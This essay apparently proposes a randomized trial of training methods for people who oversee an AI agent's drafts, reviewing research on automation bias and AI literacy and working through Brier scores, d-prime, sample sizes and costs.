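In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 Americans to an interactive web tutorial about AI, the same text as a PDF, or no tutorial. The interactive group could change settings, such as how a data set defined its categories, and see how the AI's output changed. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions based on real incidents, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. After adjusting for earlier scores, the interactive group scored about one percentage point higher than the PDF readers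 and four points higher than people with no tutorial. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the interactive tutorial helped people apply what they learned to other AI topics. Their main evidence is that this group did about as well on most other topics as on the one it had studied, but it did not do significantly better on those other topics than the PDF readers. Nobody built anything, and the tutorials took only about ten minutes, judging by what people were paid.

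In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 people play the part of a language model in training. They chose the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the better of two responses, while a display showed their loss or reward changing. Another 133 people watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause or book a certain hotel. The odds of giving in were 42% lower for the role-players than for the people who watched the video.

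That may show better judgement, but the charity was Save the Children, which is legitimate, and people can refuse every request without recognising manipulation. The video also covered different material from the role-play, so the role-players may have benefited from what they learned rather than from acting it out.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) calls for a trial much like the missing one. It would compare three conditions: a course that exposes learners to the ways AI can distort their thinking, plain instruction, and no course. It would then test learners after a delay and on unfamiliar kinds of distortion. So far, the paper's own evidence is informal observation of its author's students.

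### Six groups

A trial for overseers would need six groups. Five of them would train for ten hours each, because unequal training times made the NetLogo students' results hard to interpret.

| Group | How they spend the ten hours |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Lessons, worked examples of failures, and recordings of other people building and testing models |
| Prediction | Shorter lessons, then predicting what finished models will do, seeing the result and explaining each mistake |
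| Building | Training small language models, changing the data and settings |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning a small open model and comparing it before and after |
| Probing | Training probes on a model's activations, then checking whether the model uses what they find |
| No training | Nothing, apart from the tests that everyone takes |

The prediction group helps separate the effect of building from the effect of practice. If researchers compared builders only with the explanation group, the builders might do better just because they had practised predicting and checking. So the three hands-on groups should make as many predictions as the prediction group, perhaps 60 each, with the same feedback. Any advantage they still have over the prediction group would come from the hands-on work. The hands-on groups will have less time for lessons, but that trade-off belongs in the comparison because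 a housing office has limited time for training.

The prediction task could follow *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), in which participants predicted 20 of an AI's decisions with feedback, then 20 more without it. During the practice with feedback, people given fully correct explanations of the AI did reliably better than chance from about the seventh prediction, but no other group did, including people whose explanations were 85% correct. Trainers should therefore check the explanations they hand out, because errors in them could make the prediction group fail for a reason unrelated to prediction.

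The participants should know the job, or learn it before the trial starts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Differences in job knowledge could easily hide the effect of ten hours' training, so the researchers should test everyone on the housing rules first and spread the strongest people evenly across the groups.

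### What operators learn from failures in training

Engineers have for years studied a similar question, whether people who run automated equipment should see it fail during training. In a 2008 experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automatic aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The trainers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it did fail in training, missing two faults out of ten.

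In the test, the aid caught nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the miss, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. Three faults later the aid missed another, and this time 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned from a single miss what the second had learned in training.

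Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had learned not to rely on the alarm still relied on the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but didn't watch more closely while the alarm was silent.

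Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students on a similar simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen a wrong one followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier in the session. In the longer sessions, trust among those who had seen a wrong diagnosis partly recovered over the next 20 correct ones, but they kept checking. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for people who had seen no failure.

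However, checking the readings wasn't always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. The 2012 result suggests that training can at least reduce it if trainees see the kind of failure they will later face.

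Small models fail often, so builders will see far more failures than people in a lecture, and they might do better for that reason alone. The prediction group should see about as many failures, of the same kinds. The test should also include kinds of failure that nobody saw in training, because the housing agent will eventually produce one.

The test can also train the people who take it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes had defects that were easy to overlook. They resolved 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, perhaps because the first round had taught them to look. Researchers should give no feedback during the test and should report results on the first error each person faces separately from the rest.

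### Predicting the failures of a new model

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Researchers running a trial can't wait for harm to occur, so they have to test the skills that should prevent it.

One test would use a model that nobody saw in training. Each person reads 40 applications and gives the probability that the model will get each one wrong. Suppose it gets ten wrong, and the researchers have told everyone to expect about a quarter. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from what happened:

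Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who predicts a 25% chance of failure every time, without reading anything, scores 0.1875.

Suppose two reviewers suspect the same ten of 40 applications, and six of those ten fail. The cautious reviewer gives the ten a 60% chance of failure and the other 30 a 10% chance, while the certain reviewer gives them 100% and 0%.

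| Reviewer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1475 |
| Says 25% every time | 0.1875 |
| Certain | 0.2000 |

The reviewer who was certain picked out more than half the failures but still scores worse than someone who read nothing. This penalty for overconfidence is useful here because hands-on work may leave people too sure of themselves. The researchers should also report how many failures each person ranked among their ten most likely, because the two reviewers are equal on that measure.

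### Spotting wrong drafts

A second test would resemble the reviewers' daily work. Each person approves or rejects 100 drafts, five of which are wrong, at about a minute each. A higher error rate would make the test shorter, but people would get used to finding errors. A mismatch between practice and test cases may also have helped to spoil He and colleagues' debugging study. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should accept from a real product.

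Signal-detection theory gives a way to score this. Rejecting a wrong draft is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") shows how well someone tells the two kinds of draft apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Someone who rejects right and wrong drafts equally often has a d′ of 0.

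A suspicious reviewer rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 40% of right ones, which gives 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A relaxed reviewer rejects 60% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones, which gives 0.25 − (−0.84), also about 1.1. If each of them reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, they get these results:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 1.1 |
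| Relaxed | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 1.1 |

If a course turned the relaxed reviewer into the suspicious one, a trial that counted only the errors caught would show an improvement of a third, even though the reviewer had become quicker to object and no better at telling good drafts from bad. The office may want more objections if a wrong refusal does great harm, but it could get them just by telling reviewers to object more often.

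In the online game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation to learn to recognise it, which is fairly similar to building a model to learn how models fail. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that a change in how readily people call things false can look like a benefit of the game, depending on which items researchers choose for the test. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones.

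The same confusion can arise when people become more trusting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest form of AI advice to 66.9% with the fullest. This was because people followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise found that accepting most of a more accurate AI's advice can make up for poor judgement. Final accuracy should therefore not be the trial's main outcome.

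The researchers should also record what people do about their doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Their d′ of about 1.13 was almost the same as that of the two housing reviewers, although the experts objected much less often. But they rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. They caught 55% of the largest errors and only 29% of the smallest, so the wrong drafts in the trial should vary in how wrong they are.

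With only five wrong drafts per person, individual scores will be rough. Someone who catches all five has a hit rate of 1, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count, which makes the rate 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92. Asking people how sure they are of each decision would also let the researchers check the assumption behind d′ that the evidence for right and wrong drafts follows two bell curves of equal width.

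### Finding causes, and remembering how

To test diagnosis, the researchers could plant one fault in each of four agents. One agent might rely on an irrelevant mark, for example, while another has a badly worded instruction. Each person sees a few of the agent's bad drafts, sends the agent up to ten applications of their own and then names the cause. Because the researchers know the cause, they can score the answer without judging how well the person explains it. They can also compare how the groups test agents by looking at which applications people sent.

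Everyone should take all the tests again six weeks later, with new material, because a test at the end of a course doesn't show much about what reviewers will remember months afterward. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites evidence that training against misinformation starts to wear off after about 13 days unless people get a reminder.

### How many people

The number of people the trial needs depends on the smallest difference it should be able to detect. Researchers express this difference as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. It is a different measure from d′. A d of 0.3 would put the average builder ahead of about 62% of the prediction group. A smaller advantage would make the extra work of a building course hard to justify.

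The standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (z for the significance threshold + z for the power)² ÷ d²

Power is the chance that the trial will detect a real difference of that size. With a 5% threshold the first z is 1.96, and with 80% power the second is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. Doubling that and dividing by 0.09 gives 174.4, which rounds up to 175 people per group.

But the trial makes three main comparisons, one each for builders, fine-tuners and probers against the prediction group. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the threshold should be stricter. Dividing 5% by three raises the first z to 2.39.

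| Plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 175 |
| Three comparisons | 233 |
| Three comparisons, if a fifth of people miss the last test | 292 |
| Three comparisons, if people learn in classes of 15 | 299 |

The last row assumes that classmates' scores are slightly correlated (0.02) because they share a teacher. Teaching people individually online would avoid this correlation.

By the same formula, an experiment with 12 people per group, like Bahner and colleagues', can reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues had about 200 people per format, enough to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so their failure to find an advantage for the interactive tutorial is evidence against an advantage that large. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations,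 but their main comparison was with a fixed number, the AI's own accuracy. Detecting a difference that small between two groups would have taken 393 people in each.

An unreliable test also makes a difference between the groups harder to find. If half the variation in people's scores is noise, a true d of 0.42 will look like 0.3. This is a good reason to combine the results of several tests, and to decide how before the trial begins.

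### What it would cost

Everyone would take an hour of tests beforehand, three hours afterwards and three more after six weeks. In total, each trained person would spend 17 hours on the trial and each untrained person seven. Groups of 233 would therefore need 3,961 hours for each kind of training and 1,631 for the untrained group. At $12 an hour, the rate that both Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues paid, each trained group would cost about $47,500 and the whole trial about $257,000, not counting teachers and staff. Hiring working caseworkers would cost considerably more.

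Computing costs little by comparison. The explanation group needs none, and the prediction group needs only a few finished models to query. Builders could use the Little Language Machine on their own laptops. For probing, the trainers would run a model once over a few hundred applications and hand out the recorded activations. Only fine-tuning requires rented hardware for each learner. If a graphics chip costs $3 an hour to rent and each person uses one for four hours, fine-tuning would cost $12 per person, or about $2,800 for the group.

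In ordinary use, the bigger difference would be in teaching. An office can record lessons once and show them to everyone, while beginners training models need someone to help when they get stuck. During the trial, though, every group should have the same access to a teacher, or the builders might score higher just because they got more attention.

Existing courses could provide some of the material, but there is little data on their outcomes. ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering, has participants build a transformer and study what happens inside it, but it is for people who can already program. Pope and Tedre's week of homework suits beginners better, but they tested only how participants explain errors. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a course in robotics and the use of AI where, because of a scheduling mistake, only three of the 13 trainees took the final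 AI literacy test. The course's second run ended more usefully, with a competition between the trainees and a control group of early-career intelligence specialists.

A course that already teaches both ways could run part of the trial at little extra cost. It would randomly assign half its students to build models first and the other half to first practise predicting what finished models will do, test everyone at the midpoint, and then swap the groups so that everyone gets the whole course. The midpoint test would compare builders with people who had only practised predicting. With 175 students in each group, which a popular online course could reach over a few intakes, the test would have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3.
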